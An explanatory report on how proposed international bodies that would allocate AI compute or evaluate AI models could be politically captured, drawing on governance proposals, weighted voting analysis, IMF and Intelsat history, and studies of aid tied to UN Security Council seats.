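# Political capture of international bodies that allocate AI compute or evaluate AI models

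## What would an international AI body decide, and what counts as political capture?

Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed international bodies to govern artificial intelligence (AI), often modelled on the organisations that oversee nuclear material or civil aviation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, counts 49 such proposals. Many of the proposed bodies would allocate compute, evaluate AI models, or both. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Allocating it means deciding which countries or organisations may buy AI chips, train large models or use shared machines. Evaluating a model means testing what it can do and how safely it behaves. Either kind of decision can help one country's industry and hold back another's, so rival members have a reason to want influence over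 it.

As of late November 2026, no international body has binding power to allocate AI compute or evaluate AI models. Governments license chip exports under their own laws, and national institutes test models, sometimes jointly. The newest intergovernmental organisation in the field is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that 29 countries had signed its founding treaty in July. Two other reports describe its aims as cooperation and safe, fair and beneficial AI, and neither mentions a power to allocate compute or test models (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026; Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

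The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he asked them only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The designs discussed below are therefore only proposals.

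### Why compute is governable at all

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is by far the easiest of the three to control. Anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run often needs thousands of them in one data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and officials can count chips and measure their output. A handful of firms dominate key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

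An authority that uses these properties can influence who builds which AI systems, and when. Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power among the risks. They also note that governing through compute has limits, because some dangerous narrow models need little compute and better algorithms make any fixed ceiling less effective. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A body that governs through compute would therefore have to keep revising its ceiling, and members could press their interests at each revision.

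Compute is also very unevenly spread. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a November 2025 memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, puts the United States' share of global AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent, citing data from the research group Epoch AI. Its counts for October 2025, in units equivalent to Nvidia's H100 chip, are 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7 combined. The memo argues for a joint project of middle powers, and a stark gap helps that argument. Still, the shares would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that an international allocator would start with one member holding most of the compute.

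### Three things to allocate, two things to judge

The simplest thing an international body could allocate is permission to buy chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would allow monitored chip sales to treaty parties and forbid sales to everyone else. Both designs make access to chips the reward for joining, so whoever decides on membership or certification in effect decides who gets chips.

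A ceiling on training runs works differently because it binds actors that already own the hardware. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes permitting advanced AI development at a single international facility and prohibiting it everywhere else above a set amount of computation. It suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs. The body would have to decide where to set the ceiling, when to lower it and whom to admit to the exempt facility.

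Allocating time on shared machines is closer to awarding a research grant. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an optional "compute bank" that outside users could reach remotely, and Abecassis and colleagues want the middle powers in their plan to pool data centres. Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* starts more modestly, with an international registry of who owns and uses large computing clusters, which might lead to a later organisation that manages access. A body that allocates machine time has to rank projects against one another, which leaves it a good deal of discretion because competent reviewers can disagree about which project deserves the machine.

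An international AI body could judge AI models or the conduct of states and firms. A model evaluation might measure how much the model helps a user make a pathogen or break into a network. A compliance assessment would examine whether a state or firm has adopted the agreed rules and enforces them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, already assesses states in this way. It rates a country's system against 11 outcomes and publishes "black" and "grey" lists of jurisdictions with weak controls. In principle, others can expose a false result from a model test by repeating it, if they have access to the same model. An assessment of whether a regulator is effective depends more on the assessor's opinion, and it names a government.

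Compliance judgments can also affect allocation. If access to the chip market depends on certification, a biased verdict also skews who gets chips, even if no one changes the allocation rules.

### The main proposals

Ho and colleagues sort the possible functions into four idealised institutions. Each has precedents and its own difficulties.

| Institution | Main task | Precedents | Difficulties that Ho and colleagues list |
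|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Politicization; thin science |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), FATF | Persuading states to join; fast-changing risks; keeping to a sensible scope |
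| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Technology with both civil and military uses; poor infrastructure in receiving countries |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers compute and access to models | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models; drawing talent away from companies |

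The commission's experts would need what Ho and colleagues call a "clear buffer" against policymakers who act on the political and economic interests of their states. If the commission copied the IPCC, member states would nominate the experts, but research on AI risk is less mature than the climate science that helps shield the IPCC's authors. Wide geographic representation would add legitimacy but might make agreement harder to reach.

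Oddly, though, the table of challenges lists politicization only for the commission, the one institution of the four that would not distribute or forbid anything. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might join the governance organisation in return for access to AI technology or computing resources. A body that could offer such access would surely attract at least as much political pressure as a panel that writes reports.

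*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes one such body in detail. Its International AI Organization would certify states and leave national regulators to license firms and data centres. This division is partly meant to protect secrets, because international inspectors inside a leading company would learn how it builds its models, and rival governments might want that information.

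1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards. These could include licences for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations and for any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips.
2. The organisation audits each state to see whether it has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. States that pass refuse to import products containing AI from states that fail, and may refuse to export specialised chips to them.
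4. In the stronger version, a state must write those trade restrictions into its own law to gain certification, so that punishing an outsider is the default and sparing one takes a political effort.

Trager and colleagues' plan relies heavily on chip access as an incentive, and they see the danger in this. They want the governing board, where member governments and other representatives take the formal decisions, to guard against use of the organisation "for political ends outside of its mandate". They also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons, where a common interest made the work of ICAO and the IAEA easier. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by three of its authors, Trager, Kreps and Harack, allows for a start with "just a few major players", who would agree on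 the first standards among themselves, so later entrants would face rules that others had written.

According to a footnote in the plan, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for a state to receive chips, because existing export restrictions appear to depend on additional factors. Even if nobody had captured the organisation and it certified a country honestly, the exporting government could still refuse the sale for political reasons, such as disapproval of that country's allies.

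### A test for political criteria

A criterion is political if it depends on a party's alliances or ideology rather than on the technical facts or the agreed rules. One simple way to look for such a criterion is to ask whether the decision would change if the applicant's alliances changed but the technical facts did not.

A government with a certified regulator might apply to import 60,000 H100-class chips for one data centre. If the body refuses because auditors found that staff could carry chips out of the building unrecorded, the ground is technical, because a change of alliance would not affect the decision. If it refuses because the government has just signed a defence pact with a rival of the body's largest funder, the ground is political. A refusal is harder to classify when the reason is the risk that the chips will be resold to a prohibited buyer. Shipping records and past losses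 are evidence of that risk whatever the government's alliances, whereas an inference drawn only from its friendship with the prohibited buyer depends on them. Alliances can also affect which evidence is available, since an ally may share customs data that a non-ally withholds. The rules would have to specify beforehand which evidence counts, and an applicant outside the alliance would need a way to supply it.

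Under the United States' former system of country tiers, a second-tier country could receive roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents over 2025 to 2027 before licence requirements applied, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Our imaginary applicant's 60,000 chips would exceed that quota however good its security was. Whether the quota is a political criterion depends on how countries were assigned to tiers.

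Suppose the body tests two models, one from each of two rival countries, by asking them to help with 100 dangerous laboratory tasks. It has announced that a model fails if it gives useful help on more than 20. Both help on 30. If the body fails one and passes the other "subject to monitoring", and would reverse the verdicts if the developers swapped countries, the criterion is political. That would be easy to spot. A subtler method is to score both models honestly on a test that somebody chose because the rival country's model was known to do badly on it. Swapping the developers' countries would then change the choice of test but not how either model scored on a given test, so the question has to cover what the body decides to measure as well as how it marks the answers.

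The test is hard to apply in practice because nobody can rerun a real decision with different alliances. Observers have to compare applicants that differ only in their alliances, and a new body would have few such cases. A single suspicious refusal proves little. Written reasons for decisions and a record of the cases in which an ally lost would help.

### What capture is, and what it is not

Political capture occurs when one member or bloc persistently gets a body to apply the member's or bloc's own political criteria instead of the body's stated ones. One decision made under pressure is not capture, although a run of them may be. A club whose charter reserves chips for its members' allies discriminates on political grounds, and outsiders may object strongly, but it is not captured if it follows its charter.

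Some political choices are legitimate. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept, and measurement can't settle that. Two proposals from 2023 both set a threshold of 10^24 operations, but Hausenloy and colleagues would prohibit larger training runs outside one facility, while Trager and colleagues would license them. They disagree about how much danger is tolerable and what benefits are worth it. A board that picks one answer openly, by its agreed procedure, and applies it to every member has made a legitimate political choice. If the board instead set the ceiling just above what one bloc's companies need and just below what their competitors need, the rule would look neutral but still be capture, because the board would have chosen a different number had the alliances been reversed.

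Capture by companies is a separate problem. A body captured by companies favours their profits, and may do so against the wishes of every member government. Trager and colleagues call industry capture of standards bodies an ever-present concern and point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as a model for resisting it. The council's environmental, social and economic members sit in three chambers with equal voting power. Guterres made a related complaint in Barbados, saying that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX.

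Capture by companies and capture by governments will often be hard to separate in AI, because a few firms in two countries do most of the frontier development. A leading company might help write a safety test that its foreign competitors fail, and its home government might press the board to adopt it. Rules on conflicts of interest could remove the company's staff from the drafting committee, but the government would still have its votes, its money and its control over chips.

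## How can a dominant bloc control a body without breaking its rules?

A dominant bloc can usually steer an international body without violating its charter. It can use its votes, and Autumn Lockwood Payton, who studies voting rules, calls the decision procedure one of the most visible mechanisms of control in international organisations. The bloc can also use methods that mostly leave no trace in the voting record, such as settling matters before the board meets, influencing senior appointments, choosing which activities to fund, withholding something the body needs, or threatening to leave.

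### Vote shares and thresholds

Many economic bodies use weighted voting, in which members hold unequal shares of the votes, usually according to the money they have paid in. A member's share is a poor guide to its power, which also depends on the threshold for a decision and on the size of the other shares. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often each member's vote is decisive:

1. List every possible group of members that might vote yes, and keep those with enough votes to win.
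2. In each winning group, mark every member without whom the group would lose.
3. Divide each member's marks by the total number of marks.

A body might have five members with 52, 15, 12, 11 and 10 votes. The 52 is the percentage that the philosopher William MacAskill would give the United States in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a design for a joint AI project. The other four are illustrative.

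| Rule | Winning groups | 52 votes | 15 votes | 12 votes | 11 votes | 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes | 16 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of the votes | 12 | 55% | 18% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Two-thirds of the votes and three of the five members | 11 | 48% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Under a simple majority, the leader wins alone, even if the other four members all vote against it. A two-thirds rule requires 67 votes, so the leader needs either the 15-vote member or any two of the three smallest members. Those three have equal power despite their unequal votes, because any two of them can give the leader enough votes. Also requiring at least three members to agree rules out only one winning group, the leader and the 15-vote member on their own.

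The leader can veto proposals under both of the stricter rules, since the other members have only 48 votes between them. The leader's fall from 55 to 48 per cent also makes the last rule look more demanding than it is. If the other four members voted by tossing coins, a proposal that the leader supported would pass 12 times in 16 under the two-thirds rule and 11 times in 16 with the extra condition.

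The index treats all groups as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. If the 15-vote member always sided with the leader, the two would hold exactly 67 votes and could decide every question under the plain two-thirds rule. If the rule also required a minimum number of members, they would still need one of the other three. That requirement is therefore somewhat more useful against a bloc than against a leader acting alone.

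In general, a member can veto a decision if its share of the votes exceeds the gap between the threshold and 100 per cent. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, a simple majority can approve loans and many other matters, but major decisions need 70 or 85 per cent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The United States has roughly 16 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*, so it can block anything that needs 85. Amending the IMF's founding articles requires both 85 per cent of the votes and acceptance by three-fifths of the members, currently 113 countries, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. As with the double condition in the example, the added requirement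 does not remove the largest member's veto.

The US veto at the IMF also covers changes to members' votes. Congress took more than five years to approve one reform that gave emerging economies more influence, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. A deal from December 2023 would increase members' quotas, the subscriptions that largely determine their votes, while keeping the existing distribution. Congress had still not approved it when the journalists Lawder and Shalal reported on it in April 2026, although Treasury secretaries of two administrations had supported it. Some Republicans thought its promise of a future redistribution favoured China. In October the Treasury was still seeking approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. At the World Bank, where the United States also has a veto, China's share of around 6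 per cent is less than half of what the economic formula suggests, according to The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply*. An AI body with similar rules might keep its original shares long after other countries had built their own data centres.

The formula for votes can also favour one member, even when it looks technical. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 with votes in proportion to expected use, as MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Its founders estimated use from international telephone traffic, but they also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because its territory included Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and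 a cap on new members' combined share meant that it could never fall below 50.5 per cent. If an AI body weighted votes by compute, the United States would hold about 75 per cent of them, based on the estimate by Abecassis and colleagues, which is enough to meet a two-thirds threshold alone.

Intelsat's smaller members had some protection. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent together, so the United States needed some European support. For several of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. The United States had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Members took most decisions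 unanimously, but the tally doesn't show whether the allies had real influence or didn't bother to contest votes they would lose.

The American majority was temporary. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the US share at 40 per cent, which would still be enough to block decisions under a two-thirds rule. By 1979, management had passed from COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, to Intelsat itself. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the US cared most about the early choices, particularly the type of satellite, and accepted less influence later in return for a quick agreement. Its negotiators still tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. A later cap protects the other members less if the important decisions come first, as they may in AI.

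### Agenda-setting and informal practice

A 16 per cent share of the votes can block a decision but can't force one through. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone set out to explain how the United States nevertheless controlled the IMF with its share, then 17 per cent. He argues that formal rules apply in ordinary times, but that leading states exert control informally when the stakes are high.

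A state with attractive alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that seriously hurts it. Other members accept some informal interference because the organisation is worth more to them with the powerful state inside. But a leading state that interferes too often destroys the legitimacy that made the organisation useful to it. Stone thought that the IMF had already favoured American preferences so heavily that it had lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. If he is right, informal control is part of the bargain that keeps members in a body, and a written ban on it may fail just when members need it.

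*IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, Stone's study for the Fund's evaluation office, examined six crises: Mexico in 1995, Indonesia and South Korea in 1997, Russia and Brazil in 1998, and Argentina in 2001. The usual sequence was roughly as follows.

1. The country in trouble asked for a sum that it thought politically feasible. The IMF waived its normal limit of 300 per cent of the country's quota.
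2. Deputy finance ministers of the G7 countries settled the size of the loan, usually in a conference call. The United States had a central role every time.
3. The IMF's management made sure through informal contacts that the G7 supported the programme, and only then took it to the Executive Board.
4. The board, which represents the whole membership, approved the loan without formally amending its conditions.
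5. When a country later missed a condition, payments stopped unless the board granted a waiver, and large shareholders often urged management to propose one.

The IMF's board kept its formal authority, but there was little left to decide by the time it voted. The G7 countries controlled a majority of the IMF's shares, so agreement among them had much the same effect as the alliance between the two largest members in the voting example. The United States had more power than the other G7 members because it largely controlled the group's agenda and could threaten to take a discussion to a different group, such as the G5 or the G20.

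Some of Stone's findings count against a simple account of capture. In most of the six cases, American preferences differed little from those of the other G7 governments or from the IMF's preferred strategy. Private talks are also quick, which matters when a currency is collapsing, and governments that promise large sums will reasonably expect a say. Outsiders cannot fully check the case studies because they draw on highly classified IMF records. Stone regards the secrecy as the main fault because no one can establish afterwards who was responsible for a decision. He recommended releasing the documents once they were no longer operational.

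An AI body would also face emergencies. If its testers found that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the few governments with the relevant companies and chips might agree overnight which countries to cut off, then ask the full board to ratify the list a week later. Some of that haste would be justified, but the board would still need to know whether a country was on the list because of the evidence or because of its alliances, and the governments that knew would have little reason to tell it.

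### Appointments

An international body's staff decide much of what its board sees. Stone found that IMF staff had to support management's view in front of the Executive Board, which made open discussion there difficult. A member that influences senior appointments can therefore influence the agenda for years. Members can also remove a head they dislike, as members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did in 2002.

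Recent appointments at the IMF show how hard such influence is to prove. GZERO Media reported that in 2025 the Fund gave its second-highest post to Daniel Katz, a former chief of staff to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The following summer it was preparing to name Ricardo Reis, a professor at the London School of Economics, as chief economist, but dropped him at the last moment. El Cronista's *Polémica en el FMI*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times article, cites three people familiar with the process who attributed this to his earlier criticism of President Donald Trump's tariffs. Jornal Económico's *FMI nega ter afastado Ricardo Reis por críticas à política económica* (2026) reports that the IMF denied this was the reason.

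The job went to Silvana Tenreyro, another respected economist at the same university, who had also said that the tariffs would harm growth, though less vocally. If the three sources are right, the Fund applied a political criterion to a technical post. This could have happened without a request from any American official, because the managing director makes senior appointments and anyone in that position knows what the largest shareholder dislikes. At an AI body, the comparable post would be the head of testing, who would choose which capabilities to measure and might avoid a test likely to embarrass the main funder.

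### Voluntary and earmarked money

Some contributions to international bodies are compulsory, with each member's amount set by an agreed formula. Others are voluntary, and a donor can earmark them for a particular programme, reduce them or redirect them without breaking any obligation. More than 70 per cent of American contributions to United Nations entities are voluntary, against 11 per cent of Chinese ones, according to a Center for Global Development study that The Business Times reported in October 2026. The figures show how much the UN system depends on American discretion, but not whether the money changed any particular decision.

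Creditor countries have limited what the IMF could do by limiting its money. According to Stone, the net creditors, the countries that supply more of the Fund's money than they draw, held back the growth of its resources for years while the world economy expanded. The IMF then could not finance crisis programmes on its own and needed the World Bank to share the cost. After the 2008 financial crisis, the creditors reversed course and approved a tripling of the Fund's resources, but they did so through lines of credit from the major shareholders and left the quotas, which carry votes, unchanged. A tight budget alone doesn't show a political motive, since a government may limit its contributions simply to save money. Even so, the creditors decided how much the Fund could do, and they did so without the consent of the countries that might need to borrow.

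For an AI evaluator, earmarking would probably matter more than the total budget. A member could pay for tests of models whose weights (the numerical parameters needed to run them) are public, but not for tests of the closed models that its own companies sell. Even if the body used every grant as agreed and scored every model honestly, it would find more faults in one country's models than in another's because it had tested them more thoroughly.

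### Chips, models and other inputs

A body also depends on its suppliers. At Intelsat, the US government had a monopoly on the rockets that could launch a satellite, and American export rules made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military systems. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised that their technology was not good enough, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get, according to Forethought. The voting rules described above resulted from that weak position.

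The equivalent inputs in AI are chips, data centres and access to models. An allocator would depend on exporting governments, as the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues does. An evaluator would depend on developers, since it can test only the models they provide, in the form they provide them. If one country's companies allow testers to examine a model's internal workings and another's allow only typed questions, the testers will learn less about the second country's models. A government could create this difference by citing national security, and the other members could not overrule it by vote.

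One country can dominate an AI developer even if many countries own shares in it, because the country where the developer is based also controls it by law. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that investors and governments around the world could buy shares in a company that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do nearly all the work that people do. It mentions a possible limit of 20 per cent for any single country. The host government could still halt the company's work or forbid it to release a product, however few shares it owned.

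Smaller members can have leverage of this kind too. MacAskill and Hadshar note that the United States relies on allies for AI much more than it did for satellites. Nobody can currently replace what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch lithography-machine maker ASML supply. MacAskill's proposal lists threatening to withhold such equipment as one way to bring Washington into a joint project. Bostrom notes that a government with some of the data centres on its territory could seize them as a last resort. But a Dutch export ban would cost ASML its sales, and a seizure would probably end the project, so these threats might deter the leader from taking over the whole project but are unlikely to stop it from tilting an ordinary decision about who gets computing time.

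### The threat to leave

According to GZERO Media, Trump has withdrawn the United States from 66 international bodies in his second term, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN Population Fund and the International Law Commission. The United States has also left the World Health Organization. An expert panel on AI modelled on the IPCC could therefore lose the United States, its most important member, even if the panel only wrote reports.

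A country that withdraws from some international bodies makes its threats to leave others more credible. In April 2025 Bessent accused the IMF of "mission creep" and said it paid too much attention to climate, gender and social issues, but he signalled that the United States would stay. The Fund then scaled back its work on several of these subjects, and a year later he described the two sides as "very aligned now". In October 2026 the Treasury welcomed a decision to merge the IMF's climate and gender units into a broader department. That month IANS quoted him warning that the Fund must speak up about trade-distorting policies "or risk being sidelined".

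GZERO Media attributes the change of focus to pressure from the administration. The timing fits that explanation, but many critics with no ties to Washington also want the IMF to concentrate on financial stability, and its management may have agreed with them. It would be stronger evidence of political influence if the Fund became less willing to criticise American economic policy than that of other countries. GZERO Media treats this as the ultimate test and leaves the answer open.

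A threat to leave gives the most influence to the member with the best alternative. In Stone's view, only the United States has attractive unilateral options across many fields. European Union countries can sometimes make a credible threat as a group, while poor states depend on international organisations and may have to ask the United States to intervene for them in return for political concessions. AI would start from a similar imbalance. A country with most of the world's compute could leave an allocator and carry on, whereas a country that needed the allocator's permission to buy chips could not. Leaving would still deprive the leading country of its vote and any say over the remaining members' rules, so a credible threat that it never carries out is more useful to it.

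### A majority as the price of entry

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", allows much of this by design. It would create an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity. Eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies would have none. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day.

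Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could decide them alone. For major decisions, the plan's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty in its appendix mentions only the two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders have exactly 67 per cent of the equity, so together they could outvote everyone else. If companies bought the full 23 per cent of equity open to them and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would reach the two-thirds threshold alone. The only check left in the voting rules would then be the agreement of the other founders, which the draft treaty does not mention.

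The draft's list of major decisions matters just as much. It includes the choice of developer, the release of a model and whether a non-member is in good standing. A country could lose that standing for "aggressive action" against a member, a term open to wide interpretation, and would then be cut off from all AI-related trade. The list does not include permission for a member to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project, or changes to that ceiling. A simple majority would decide both unless members classed them as enforcement. On this reading, the United States could decide alone which of its partners might train a large model, a power over compute as direct as any in the proposals so far.

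MacAskill calls his plan tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. He gives the United States a majority to make the plan feasible. He argues that the country already dominates AI and, without an international project, would most likely dominate AGI too. It would probably not join a project that gave it less than a majority. Bostrom similarly says that more inclusive schemes, such as a project under the United Nations, may not suit the governments and funders that would have to agree to them.

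The objection to giving the United States a majority of the votes is that it makes capture a condition of entry. An openly granted majority is not capture in itself, but the project's stated aim is to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity, and the voting rules would let the United States put its own political criteria first on any question that needs only a simple majority. The other members would also have promised to stop training frontier models outside the project, so they would have fewer alternatives than before they joined. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. The arrangement would last until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, so the American majority would probably cover the period when control mattered most.

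MacAskill also proposes physical checks. Leaders of all the founding members could shut down the data centres remotely, and nobody could decrypt a model's weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. He concedes that the United States might plausibly refuse the shutdown switches. His own feasibility argument makes that refusal likely, because a government that will not join without a majority of the votes has little reason to let eight others switch off its machines. A middle power might still prefer a minority stake to none. The bargain offers much less to a country outside the project, because it would have to trust the project's verdict on its good standing even though its main rival might hold most of the votes.

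## Do multilateral bodies allocate scarce goods less politically than single governments?

The best statistical evidence on how international bodies allocate scarce goods comes from foreign aid and development lending, where researchers have decades of records on who received what. *Trading Favors?* (2020), a study of aid to members of the UN Security Council, notes that multilateral donors such as the World Bank have a reputation for being less political than single governments. On average they do seem less political, but when a body's dominant member cares about a particular decision, politics can affect the body's lending about as strongly as it affects that member's own aid.

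### A natural experiment at the Security Council

Elections to the UN Security Council offer a reasonable substitute for an experiment testing whether loan decisions are political. Five of the Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto resolutions. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members need the support of at least four elected members. A country's vote therefore matters much more to the great powers during its term, while its poverty hardly changes.

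The elections are not random. Regional groups nominate the candidates and two-thirds of the General Assembly must approve them, which in practice favours regional powers such as Brazil and Japan. Researchers therefore compare each country with itself in other years, using an equation of roughly this form:

ln(aid) = β × (1 if the country is on the Council, 0 if not) + controls + country effect + year effect + error

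The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, and the year effect for changes that affect every recipient. The percentage change associated with a seat is e^β − 1. Suppose a country normally receives $20 million a year, and aid to all developing countries rises by 10 per cent in the year it joins the Council. Researchers would expect it to receive $22 million. If it receives $35 million, they attribute the extra $13 million, an increase of 59 per cent, to the seat.

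### American aid and UN aid

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) applied this method to American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN development aid from 1960 to 2001. It also sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council, assuming that a vote is worth more when the Council is in the news. The table converts the paper's coefficients into percentages. "Significant" means significant at the 5 per cent level, and "weak" means significant only at the 10 per cent level.

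| Years on the Council | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| All years | +59% (weak) | +8% (not significant) |
| Least newsworthy years | −8% (not significant) | −10% (not significant) |
| Moderately newsworthy years | +54% (not significant) | −6% (not significant) |
| Most newsworthy years | +169% (significant) | +53% (significant) |
| Most newsworthy years, leaving out countries that received no aid that year | +40% (significant) | +14% (weak) |

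The gain came mostly in newsworthy years, which is the best evidence that the seat itself brought in the money. A seat drawing attention to a country's poverty would not explain this pattern, nor would a country winning both a seat and more aid because it was becoming more active abroad. Governments start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so Angola and Cameroon could not have known that their terms would coincide with the American push for war in Iraq. American aid also followed the timing of the seat. It was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term and fell back soon afterwards.

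American aid rose more than UN aid when a developing country joined the Security Council. Kuziemko and Werker suggest this is because one government can redirect its own money, whereas officials from several countries have to cooperate to distribute the UN's. They estimate that a typical developing country on the Council could expect an extra $16 million from the United States and $1 million from the UN, or $45 million and $8 million in the years when the Council was most in the news.

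The comparison between American and UN aid is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Because the logarithm of zero does not exist, Kuziemko and Werker entered $1 for any country that received no American aid in a given year. A rise from nothing to $1 million then counts as a millionfold increase, which inflates the average. Without those cases, the rise in American aid in the most newsworthy years shrinks from 169 to 40 per cent and the rise in UN aid from 53 to 14 per cent. American aid still rises about three times as much as UN aid. In the same calculation, countries that served in the least newsworthy years received about 41 per cent less American aid than usual. This fits poorly with simple vote-buying, which would predict no change.

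Most of the rise in UN aid came through UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, whose aid to Council members rose by 63 per cent in the most newsworthy years. Aid from the UN Development Programme rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant. The three other large agencies showed no clear pattern. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American, and the agency consulted the State Department on some policy decisions. Kuziemko and Werker warn against concluding that the United States was spending other countries' money, because donors earmark some of their contributions for specific projects. If the extra money came from the United States, part of the UN figure is bilateral aid channelled through the UN.

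### Seats and loans at the World Bank

*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that the World Bank also gave elected Council members more projects than they would otherwise have received, but not larger loans. An additional project may be easier to justify than an oversized loan, since staff can defend it on its merits and may already be preparing it. An outsider who checked each project separately might find nothing wrong.

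A seat on the Bank's board can be valuable too. Kaja and Werker (2010) report in *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* that developing countries on the board could expect more than double the funding that other countries received from the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the arm of the Bank that lends on ordinary terms. The difference averaged $60 million and grew when demand for IBRD loans was high, particularly for countries in the most influential seats. Kaja and Werker think informal rules and norms in the boardroom explain this better than votes do.

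This is favouritism, but not necessarily capture by a dominant bloc. The beneficiaries were borrowers, and a norm that directors look after one another's loans could produce the result without any pressure from Washington. Giving poorer countries seats on a governing board may therefore replace one bias with another that favours whichever countries hold seats. Kaja and Werker found no significant effect at the International Development Association (IDA), the arm that lends to poor countries on easy terms, even though it has the same board.

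### The dirty-work hypothesis

*Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the United States, though it can pay countries directly, also influences the World Bank and the IMF because it wants to hide some of its favours from voters at home. Open aid to an ally is routine, but open aid to an unfriendly government gives the president's opponents something to attack. If the IMF lends the money instead, voters can't easily tell who arranged it, and the president can blame the Fund's management or its other members. The receiving government may also prefer an IMF loan if it has built its reputation on opposing Washington.

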